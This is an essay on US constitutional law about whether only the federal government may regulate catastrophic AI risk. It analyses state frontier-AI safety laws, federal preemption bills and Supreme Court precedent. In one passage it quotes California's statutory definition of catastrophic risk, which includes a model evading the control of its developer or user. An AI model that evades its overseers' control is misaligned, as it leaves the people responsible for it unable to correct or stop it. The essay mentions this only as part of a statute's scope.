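# State authority over biosafety, epidemics and cybersecurity, and the claim that catastrophic AI risk is exclusively federal

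## The dispute and the law behind it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a handful of companies train them. Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require those companies to plan for catastrophes their models might help cause, chiefly attacks with biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. The White House and some members of Congress argue that only the federal government should regulate risks of this size, citing interstate commerce and national security. Defenders of the state laws reply that states have long dealt with dangers of this kind. States regulate laboratories, quarantine the sick and oversee water systems, and New York fines banks for weak cybersecurity.

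The dispute is over whether a state that can license a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens, and fine a bank for poor defenses against hackers, can also require an AI developer to plan for biological and cyber catastrophes.

Whether catastrophic AI risk is exclusively federal involves three separate questions. The first is whether the Constitution bars states from regulating that risk at all. If it doesn't, the second is whether states may regulate only until Congress displaces their laws. The third is whether Congress should displace them, if it has that power. People on both sides tend to confuse these questions, and evidence that settles one may do little to answer the others.

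### Federal powers and state powers

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, so every federal statute must rest on one of them. Lawyers call these enumerated powers because most of them are listed in Article I, including the powers to tax and spend, raise armies, and regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. In practice the commerce power is broad, and it almost certainly covers a company that trains an AI model in one state and sells access to it in all fifty.

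The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The broadest of the states' powers is the police power, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people. Building codes, medical licenses and restaurant inspections all rest on it. A state that passes a safety law therefore doesn't have to point to a clause in the Constitution that authorizes it. Anyone who challenges the law has to show that the Constitution or federal law forbids it.

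On most subjects, the federal and state governments have concurrent authority, which means both may legislate and federal law prevails in a conflict. Fraud is an example, since the same scheme can break both federal and state law. On a few subjects, the federal government has exclusive authority, and states may not legislate even when Congress is silent. Coining money is the clearest example, because Article I expressly forbids states to do it. Calling catastrophic AI risk "exclusively federal" in the strict sense puts it in the same category as coining money, which is a much stronger claim than saying that Congress could take over the subject if it chose.

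The Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have drawn from Congress's commerce power, also limits states. Even where Congress has not acted, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. The doctrine restricts how a state regulates, for instance by barring it from favoring its own firms, but it does not bar states from regulating whole subjects such as safety.

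### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". When a valid federal law displaces a state law, lawyers speak of preemption, and courts recognize three kinds:

- Express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into the statute. Federal cigarette law, for example, forbids states to require their own health warnings on cigarette packs.
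- Field preemption, where federal law occupies a subject so fully that courts infer no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal registration papers, because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration.
- Conflict preemption, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs the federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court rejected a state-law claim that a carmaker should have fitted an airbag, since federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

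Congress can also add a savings clause, which preserves some or all state law on the same subject. A federal standard is called a floor if it lets states go further and a ceiling if it forbids them to. Much of the argument over AI bills is about which of these Congress should write.

A long record of state safety regulation helps the states most when Congress has been silent or unclear about displacing state law. Under *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), courts assume that a federal statute leaves the states' traditional police powers alone unless displacing them was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply this presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. The states' record therefore helps them much less when a statute plainly specifies which state laws it displaces.

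A president cannot preempt state law just by signing an executive order, which has legal force only so far as a statute or the president's own constitutional powers support it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this limit to a memorandum in which President George W. Bush called on state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican nationals, in line with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas. A president can still direct federal agencies to act or the Justice Department to sue, and an agency's regulations can preempt state law where Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject.

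Congress also faces a limit. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to do. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A valid preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's own powers, and a court must be able to read it as a rule for private parties. The provision's effect matters more than its wording. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded as a command to states, barring them from passing laws on airline prices and routes, but the Court cited it as valid preemption because it gives airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of most state rules.

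An AI statute that put federal duties on developers and shielded them from further state duties would probably pass this test. A bare ban on state AI laws would be easier to attack, though its defenders could answer that it gives private companies a right to operate free of those laws, much as the airline statute does.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start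 of 2027.

All three apply to very few companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reports the same revenue threshold for New York, and Illinois's audit rule also applies to large frontier developers.

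The definition of catastrophic risk ties these laws to biosafety and cybersecurity. Under SB 53, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

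Other states have set similar thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the thresholds in current state bills at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. All the bills cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The European Union's broader rules extend to harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

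The main disclosure duty is to write and publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Companies may usually redact it. SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a legal commentary, calls the three laws' transparency provisions substantially identical and describes California's as light by design. It notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

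California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's financial regulator will administer, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The states differ more sharply on audits. The first version of RAISE would have required outside evaluations, and legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final law includes one. According to CSIS, the laws instead require companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", but the statute gives no state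 agency explicit power to write rules defining that term.

These duties are modest compared with those in SB 1047, which was vetoed. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills from California, New York and Illinois. The three states mainly require developers to make a plan, publish it and report when something goes badly wrong.

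### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that preempts the three statutes. It came closest in 2025, when the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its version of the bill. The moratorium would have displaced most AI-specific state laws and put, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing" in their place, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think about preemption that comes with federal safety rules.

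President Trump then turned to executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

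The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. That is too broad as a general claim, since agencies with the right statutory powers can preempt state law by regulation. But EPIC has the stronger argument about this document, because a policy statement is not a regulation, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency's mere assertion that its rules displaced state law.

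No court has yet tested the administration's theories on a frontier safety law. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed two suits, one from xAI and one from the Justice Department, and neither challenged SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. Both concerned Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 statute mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced that act in May 2026 before any judge ruled.

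Meanwhile, the administration's view of the danger changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding software vulnerabilities, and in June the White House set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models before release. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that the episode proves Congress needs to act, because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI.

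In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. The draft would create federal disclosure, incident-reporting and auditing rules much like those of the states, and let a federal agency fill in the details. In exchange, it would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not generally applicable laws or rules on what happens after deployment. Bullock judged it the best federal framework so far but opposed it as written. He argued that a court would probably read the quoted words to cover more than the three frontier laws, so the draft would displace more state law than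 its federal rules would replace.

The sponsors narrowed the clause in their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) went to two House committees on July 23, 2026. One cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, argued in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the country needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress". The bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), adopts the states' compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defines catastrophic risk almost as California does. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and undergo annual compliance audits, and the largest would also have to retain a federally licensed organization to assess their safety measures continuously. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for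 up to 45 days.

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. A court might have to decide how a ban on "new" obligations applies to SB 53, which was already in force. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and to sue for penalties, so even this bill does not treat catastrophic AI risk as exclusively federal.

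In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the reporting, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would override state AI laws, let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. In one version, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had published no text when the talks stalled later that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks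 stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own principles, built around federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The November midterms changed the bargaining because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills the outgoing Congress does not pass. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees an opening for a federal standard. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The revision calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective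 ones in force. This would give the states and the federal government concurrent authority over catastrophic AI risk by statute, though Congress would still have to specify who decides which state laws are more protective.

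## What "exclusively federal" can mean

### The argument for exclusivity

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, has made the fullest case that frontier AI belongs to the federal government alone. It appears in an essay for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, and with footnotes in testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier's *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). The argument has five steps:

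1. The federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the economic and political stability of the whole country, while states have wide discretion over local concerns.
2. When Congress has not acted on such a national matter, its silence does not allow the states to act.
3. The founders wanted a national government that could meet emergencies, and "contagions, wars, and economic collapse" were emergencies of this kind.
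4. Advanced AI also threatens national security and economic stability. It has made biological weapons easier to build and use, and defenses have not kept pace.
5. Regulation of frontier models therefore falls "squarely and exclusively" to the national government.

Frazier would still let states regulate how people use AI within their borders. They could police deceptive practices, set standards for the AI they buy and require disclosures in particular settings, but they could not regulate the development of frontier models. Frazier adds that developers can't afford a separate training run for each state. That objection concerns burdens on interstate commerce and would not make the subject exclusively federal.

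The fourth step is the least disputed, since California, New York and Illinois passed their laws out of the same fear. The argument depends mostly on the second step, for which the testimony offers little support. The testimony's footnote for the claim about federal silence cites one law review article, marked "contra" because its author disagrees.

The history behind the third step is also weak. Frazier gives no source for the sentence about contagions. The quotation just before it, credited to Jefferson, comes from a letter Alexander Hamilton wrote in September 1780, complaining that Congress lacked the means to meet public emergencies. That is a good reason to give Congress more power, but not to take power from the states. The law also treats the three emergencies differently. The Constitution expressly forbids states to wage war unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. It has no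 such clause for contagions, and states were running quarantines before it existed. Economic collapse is a mixed case, since states may not coin money but do charter and supervise banks.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of requests to Congress, makes a shorter version of the argument. It proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their general laws against fraud, their laws protecting consumers and children, their zoning authority, and control over their own use of AI.

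This is a request for preemption, which Congress would hardly need to grant if the Constitution already kept states out. The same applies to *Why the Feds — Not the States — Should Take the Lead*, Frazier's earlier column in Governing during the 2025 moratorium debate. It put AI "squarely in the domain of the federal government" under the Commerce Clause and concluded that Congress had the authority to pass a moratorium. That is probably right, but it is a much weaker claim than the later one of exclusive authority.

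Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a commentary on the White House framework, accepts that AI is interstate and matters to national security, but calls these "reasons why Congress can or should regulate AI—not reasons why states cannot". This is right about commerce, since states regulate cars, packaged food and bank loans even though all of them cross state lines. The argument is incomplete on foreign policy, because the Supreme Court has occasionally struck down a state law for intruding on foreign affairs when no federal statute forbade it. Whether state AI laws could be struck down on the same ground depends on what "exclusively federal" means.

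### Four different claims

People who call catastrophic AI risk exclusively federal could be making any of these claims:

- **Constitutional bar.** The Constitution itself takes the subject away from the states, whether or not Congress has acted.
- **Occupied field.** Existing federal statutes already preempt the whole field.
- **Intrusion on foreign affairs or war.** States may regulate the subject in general, but a particular state law interferes with federal control of diplomacy or the military.
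- **Better policy.** States have the power to regulate, but the country would be better off if only the federal government did.

A court can strike down a state law on any of these grounds except better policy, which is an argument for Congress.

### A bar in the Constitution itself

Frazier relies heavily on Hamilton, who addressed this question in *Federalist* No. 32. Opponents of the proposed Constitution feared that a federal power to tax would end the states' own. Hamilton answered that the states would keep every power they had before, except in three cases. The first is where the Constitution expressly makes a federal power exclusive, as it does for governing the capital district. The second is where it gives a power to Congress and forbids it to the states, as it does for most taxes on imports. The third is where a state power would be "absolutely and totally contradictory and repugnant"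 to a federal one. Hamilton's example was naturalization, where Congress must set a uniform rule, which would be impossible if each state could set its own.

Catastrophic AI risk doesn't fit the first two cases. Article I, Section 10 lists what states may not do, including making treaties, coining money and, without Congress's consent, keeping troops in peacetime. The list doesn't include epidemics, dangerous research or new technology. That leaves the third case, repugnancy, which is hard to show for the laws now in force. A developer can publish one safety plan for California and file another with a federal agency, just as a company can pay both state and federal income tax.

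The phrase "inherently interstate" has more support in precedent than its critics allow. In *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), the Supreme Court reasoned that some subjects of commerce are "in their nature national" and need a uniform rule, so only Congress may regulate them. The Court later used this idea to stop states from setting rates for interstate rail journeys. Someone who thinks fifty sets of rules for training AI models would be unworkable could plausibly cite *Cooley*.

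But in *Cooley* the Court upheld a Pennsylvania rule that required ships using the port of Philadelphia to take on a local pilot or pay a fee, even though the ships were in interstate and foreign trade. It held that local safety rules could stand until Congress replaced them. Modern courts have also largely stopped sorting subjects into national and local, and instead apply the Dormant Commerce Clause's tests of discrimination and undue burden.

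### Fields that Congress has occupied

The Supreme Court held that federal law filled the field in *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956) but not in *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Labs* (1985). Together, the cases show what it takes for federal law to fill a field.

Steve Nelson, an acknowledged member of the Communist Party, was convicted of sedition under Pennsylvania law and sentenced to twenty years in prison. The state's supreme court threw out the conviction because the evidence concerned only sedition against the United States, which Congress had made a federal crime in the Smith Act of 1940. The US Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, and Chief Justice Earl Warren gave three reasons.

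The first reason was how much Congress had already legislated. It had followed the Smith Act with the Internal Security Act of 1950, which made Communist organizations register, and the Communist Control Act of 1954. Warren read the three statutes together as a plan that left the states no room. The second reason was that sedition against the United States is an offense against the nation, so the federal interest dominates. The third was that state prosecutions could interfere with federal enforcement. Since 1939 the federal government had asked local police to give the FBI everything they learned about subversion. In Pennsylvania, even a private citizen could start a sedition case.

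*Nelson* is the best field preemption case for people who want states kept out of AI safety. It concerned national security, the threat was nationwide, and 42 states had laws on the subject that were "in no sense uniform". But Warren limited the ruling in ways that help the states. It did not affect state sedition laws at times when the federal government had not occupied the field, and it did not limit a state's right to protect itself "at any time against sabotage or attempted violence of all kinds". The federal government had not asked for exclusivity, and its lawyers argued on Pennsylvania's side. Three years later, in *Uphaus v. Wyman*, the Court allowed New Hampshire to investigate subversion aimed at the state itself.

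The *Hillsborough* case was about blood plasma. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had detailed rules for centers that buy plasma from donors, and in 1980 Hillsborough County, Florida, added its own. Centers had to pay for a license and admit county inspectors. Donors had to take a hepatitis test, pass a breath test for alcohol before each donation and use only one center. A company with eight centers around the country sued. It argued that the FDA's rules left no room for local ones, that the federal interest in plasma was dominant, and that the county's requirements would raise production costs by about 15 percent and shrink the national supply.

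The Court ruled unanimously for the county. When the FDA issued its rules in 1973, it said it did not intend to displace local ones. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that even without that statement, the detail in the federal rules would not have been enough to displace local rules, since agencies normally go into detail. The Court found the company's fears about supply too speculative. It also found that the federal interest in uniformity was limited to minimum standards, so stricter local standards did not harm it.

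Marshall also answered the argument from importance, which is a major part of Frazier's case. He wrote that "every subject that merits congressional legislation is, by definition, a subject of national concern". To decide whether a federal law is exclusive, courts look for special features, such as the Constitution's commitment of foreign affairs to the national government, rather than ranking statutes by importance. Marshall found no such features in plasma regulation, because health and safety have historically been matters of local concern.

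The two cases came out differently because of what Congress and its agencies had done, and because of whether the states were doing a job they had traditionally done. The size of the danger doesn't explain the difference, since contaminated plasma can kill people in many states and Nelson's speeches and pamphlets were unlikely to overthrow any government. A state law meant to stop a mass poisoning or a cyberattack on a water system looks more like *Hillsborough* in terms of the states' traditional role. It also comes close to the power to protect against sabotage and violence that Warren preserved for the states.

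### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the nearest American example of an exclusively federal technology. It grew out of a weapons program, and an accident could harm people across several states. After the Second World War the federal government held a monopoly over nuclear materials. Congress relaxed the monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to let private companies build reactors.

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the federal government complete control over the safety and "nuclear" side of generating power. States keep their traditional authority over economic questions,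 such as whether they need another plant, what kind it should be and what customers should pay. A reactor with nowhere to put its spent fuel was a hazard, but it was also a bad investment because it might have to shut down. The Court accepted California's claim that its purpose was economic and upheld the law. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the outcome surprised many observers.

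So a state may not write its own safety standards for reactors, but it may refuse to allow reactors for economic reasons. A year later the Court found another limit on federal control. Karen Silkwood worked at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors repeatedly found plutonium on her, and a company team then found it in her apartment. She died that month in an unrelated car accident. Her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, under Oklahoma law, and a jury awarded $505,000 in damages plus $10 million to punish the company.

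In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), five Supreme Court justices held that federal law did not preempt a $10 million punitive award against Kerr-McGee. The company had argued that the award amounted to safety regulation. That argument is reasonable, because the threat of such a large verdict can change a company's behavior as much as a regulation can. But Congress had known that federal regulators had exclusive authority over nuclear safety, and had still assumed that injured people could sue under state law.

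The most recent nuclear case shows how closely courts keep to the boundaries Congress drew. Virginia banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a very large deposit argued that the state's real worry was radiation. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. The Atomic Energy Act gives federal regulators authority over processing uranium ore and storing the waste, but not over conventional mining on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, refused to search for the legislature's motives. The other three agreed with the result but thought he had discussed motive more than necessary. The dissenters would have let the company try to prove that Virginia was using the ban to regulate nuclear safety.

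Congress created federal control of nuclear safety by statute and has since given part of it back to the states. A 1959 amendment lets federal regulators hand states the job of licensing and inspecting many users of radioactive materials, such as hospitals and industrial firms, and about forty states have taken it on. A hypothetical "Frontier AI Act" modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could give the federal government the same degree of control over AI safety, but the dangers of AI alone do not establish that control.

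The White House request would bar states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. Even the nuclear industry, which has the strongest federal safety regime in the country, did not get blanket protection from state penalties for the harm its materials caused. The parallel isn't exact, because Silkwood's case concerned the company's own plutonium and not a customer's crime.

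### Foreign affairs and war

In foreign affairs, the federal side can cite *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law as applied because it intruded into foreign affairs, even though no federal statute or treaty prohibited it. The case involved an Oregon woman who died without a will and whose heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans the same right and if the heirs would receive the property without confiscation. State judges therefore had to decide how foreign governments treated property, and some had denounced communism while doing so. The Court ruled against Oregon even though the Justice Department had told it that the law did not unduly interfere with American diplomacy.

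*Zschernig* is still good law, but the Supreme Court has rarely relied on it. In later cases, the Court has preferred to find a conflict with a specific federal action. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it struck down Massachusetts's boycott of companies doing business with Burma because the boycott conflicted with a federal sanctions statute.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) matters more for AI because it shows that federal foreign policy can preempt a state law even when the law only requires disclosure. California required insurers operating in the state to publish information about policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. Meanwhile, the president had signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favored a voluntary settlement process.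 The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with that policy and was therefore preempted.

A footnote in *Garamendi* explains how the states' regulatory record could matter. If a state takes a position on foreign policy with no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility, a court may strike down its law without finding any conflict with federal policy. If the state is acting within its traditional competence, it may make sense to require a conflict, and a clearer one where the state's interest is stronger. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this reasoning in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) when it struck down a law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to file insurance claims, because the law's real purpose was to make a statement about a foreign policy question.

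*Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) shows how much Congress can do about national defense, but it offers little support for the claim that states are powerless when Congress has done nothing. The Court did describe the Constitution as making a "complete delegation of authority" to the federal government to provide for the common defense, which makes the war powers seem at first a better basis for exclusivity. But the case was about a statute Congress had passed to protect returning service members. Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and Army reservist, came home from Iraq with damaged lungs and sued under that statute, claiming that Texas had refused to find him suitable work. Texas replied that a state can't be sued without its consent. The Court held, five to four, that the states had given up that immunity when they joined the Union, so far as Congress uses its war powers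 to authorize such suits.

The Court addressed federal silence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided in April 2026. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding seventeen. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. Winston Hencely, a soldier who fractured his skull stopping the bomber from reaching a larger crowd, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. Fluor and the federal government argued, among other things, that the structure of the Constitution barred any such suit arising from a combat zone.

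Six justices let the suit go ahead, even though an American base in an active war is about as federal a setting as there is. Justice Clarence Thomas, repeating a line from an earlier case, wrote that preemption cannot exist "in vacuo". It must have a basis in the Constitution's text or a federal statute, and the argument from structure had neither. He pointed out that during the Second World War the Court had let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to a contractor supplying soldiers on a military base. Unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies. Thomas added that the war zone setting "perhaps" made this a good case for Congress to step in, but it did not allow courts to bar every such suit themselves.

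*Hencely* has limits. The Court left in place a 1988 decision that protects contractors sued for doing what the government told them to do, whereas Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The majority also accepted that in a few areas of "uniquely federal interests," federal policy overrides state law when the two significantly conflict.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote the dissent most useful to defenders of federal exclusivity. He traces the idea to 1819, when the Court barred Maryland from taxing a national bank although no statute forbade the tax. He argues that the Constitution's structure makes some domains federal, most clearly war and foreign affairs, and that courts should not presume that state safety laws survive there. Even in those domains, he would preempt only state law that "substantially interferes"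 with the federal government's use of its powers. Fluor planned to blame the military's own decisions at trial, so Alito could describe specific harms, including the cross-examination of officers and the disclosure of sensitive documents. Someone challenging a state AI law on this theory would have to show comparable harms, and would be relying on a view that received only three votes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists three options for Congress: leave the matter to the courts, shield contractors from suits like Hencely's, or make clear that they have no such shield. Congress has already protected contractors that test atomic weapons. If Congress has to pass a statute to block state negligence claims arising on a battlefield, it will almost certainly need one to exempt a company's data center from state safety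 law.

### Chemical weapons and ordinary crime

The hardest case for both sides involves a chemical weapon. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received six years in prison.

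The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's chemical weapons conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Roberts, writing for six justices, began with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas and contrasted it with what he called "a purely local crime". The statute seemed to cover Bond because it reached almost any toxic chemical used for a non-peaceful purpose. But Roberts read it narrowly, reasoning that federal law should not take over ordinary crime, which is mainly the states' responsibility, unless Congress makes that intention clear.

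*Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* explains that the majority in *Bond* avoided the constitutional questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that three concurring justices would have held that the treaty power could not support Bond's punishment. The question of whether the Commerce Clause could support it was not before the Court.

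Defenders of state AI laws can find considerable support in *Bond*. An international treaty and a federal statute cover chemical weapons, which is far more federal law than frontier AI has. Yet the Court was careful to preserve the states' authority over poisoning. It would be odd if states could punish a chemical attack but had no power to reduce the chance of one.

Roberts also wrote a passage that helps the other side. He said that the federal government has a substantial interest in prosecuting assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, and that these crimes have "not traditionally been left predominantly to the States". State frontier AI laws address mass suffering rather than injuries like the burned thumb in *Bond*, so the states can't use the case to show that catastrophic attacks are mainly theirs to deal with. But "predominantly" still leaves room for a state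 role, which the states already exercise through their criminal codes.

California has had its own statute on weapons of mass destruction since 1999. The statute makes it a felony to possess, make or acquire a chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapon without lawful authority. Using one in a way that could cause widespread illness or injury carries a life sentence, without parole if somebody dies. A separate section restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens. New York has had graded crimes for possessing and using chemical and biological weapons since 2004. Pennsylvania makes it a felony to cause a "catastrophe" by releasing poison gas, radioactive material or another destructive substance. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, put a similar crime in its Model Penal Code in 1962.

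Federal law punishes much of the same conduct. A defendant charged under one of these state laws could cite *Nelson* and argue that Congress has occupied the field, and the prosecutor could answer with Warren's exception for sabotage and violence. I think most judges would find the prosecutor's argument stronger.

These state criminal laws only partly support the states' case, because they punish people who build or use weapons, whereas SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 put duties on a company whose product a stranger might misuse. But the weapons laws do show that neither the scale of the harm nor the existence of an arms treaty prevents states from legislating on a subject.

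### AI while Congress is silent

No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier developers, so a claim that Congress has occupied the field has very little support. The Justice Department could try to combine export controls, criminal weapons laws and the White House's testing program into a single field, as Warren did with three statutes in *Nelson*. But all three of Warren's statutes dealt with subversion. Export controls govern who abroad may have a technology, the weapons laws punish attackers, and the testing program is voluntary. None of them sets rules for how a developer must plan for a catastrophe. Executive Order 14365 can't substitute for a statute either.

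A constitutional bar would have to come from *Cooley*'s idea of inherently national subjects or from the structural reasoning in Alito's dissent. After *Hencely*, a lower court would have trouble applying either to a law about corporate safety plans. The Supreme Court could change its mind, and three justices find structural arguments more persuasive than the majority does. But the examples those justices give are wars, embassies and federal officers, and nobody has shown how a published safety framework would impede any of those.

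A challenge is most likely to succeed on foreign affairs grounds, though probably against one provision at a time. If the Commerce Department ordered a developer to keep a model's capabilities secret from foreign nationals and a state required the developer to publish them, the developer could not obey both, and the federal order would override the state requirement. SB 53 mostly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact published information to protect national security or comply with federal law. A state ban on selling AI models to companies with Chinese customers would conflict with *Crosby* or *Zschernig*.

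If a state's disclosure rules undercut an international agreement on testing frontier models, the agreement might preempt them under *Garamendi*, but the outcome would be uncertain. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court described *Garamendi* and similar cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents settle private claims against foreign governments or nationals. An agreement on AI testing would not settle such claims, so the president would have a stronger case for preemption if a treaty or statute supported the agreement.

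The history of state regulation could affect a real case here. Under the *Garamendi* footnote, a court might strike down a state law over a faint conflict if it saw catastrophic AI risk as a new subject invented by legislators thinking about geopolitics, but it would want a clear conflict if it saw the subject as part of the states' long-standing work of preventing poisonings, outbreaks and failures of essential services.

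### The argument from better policy

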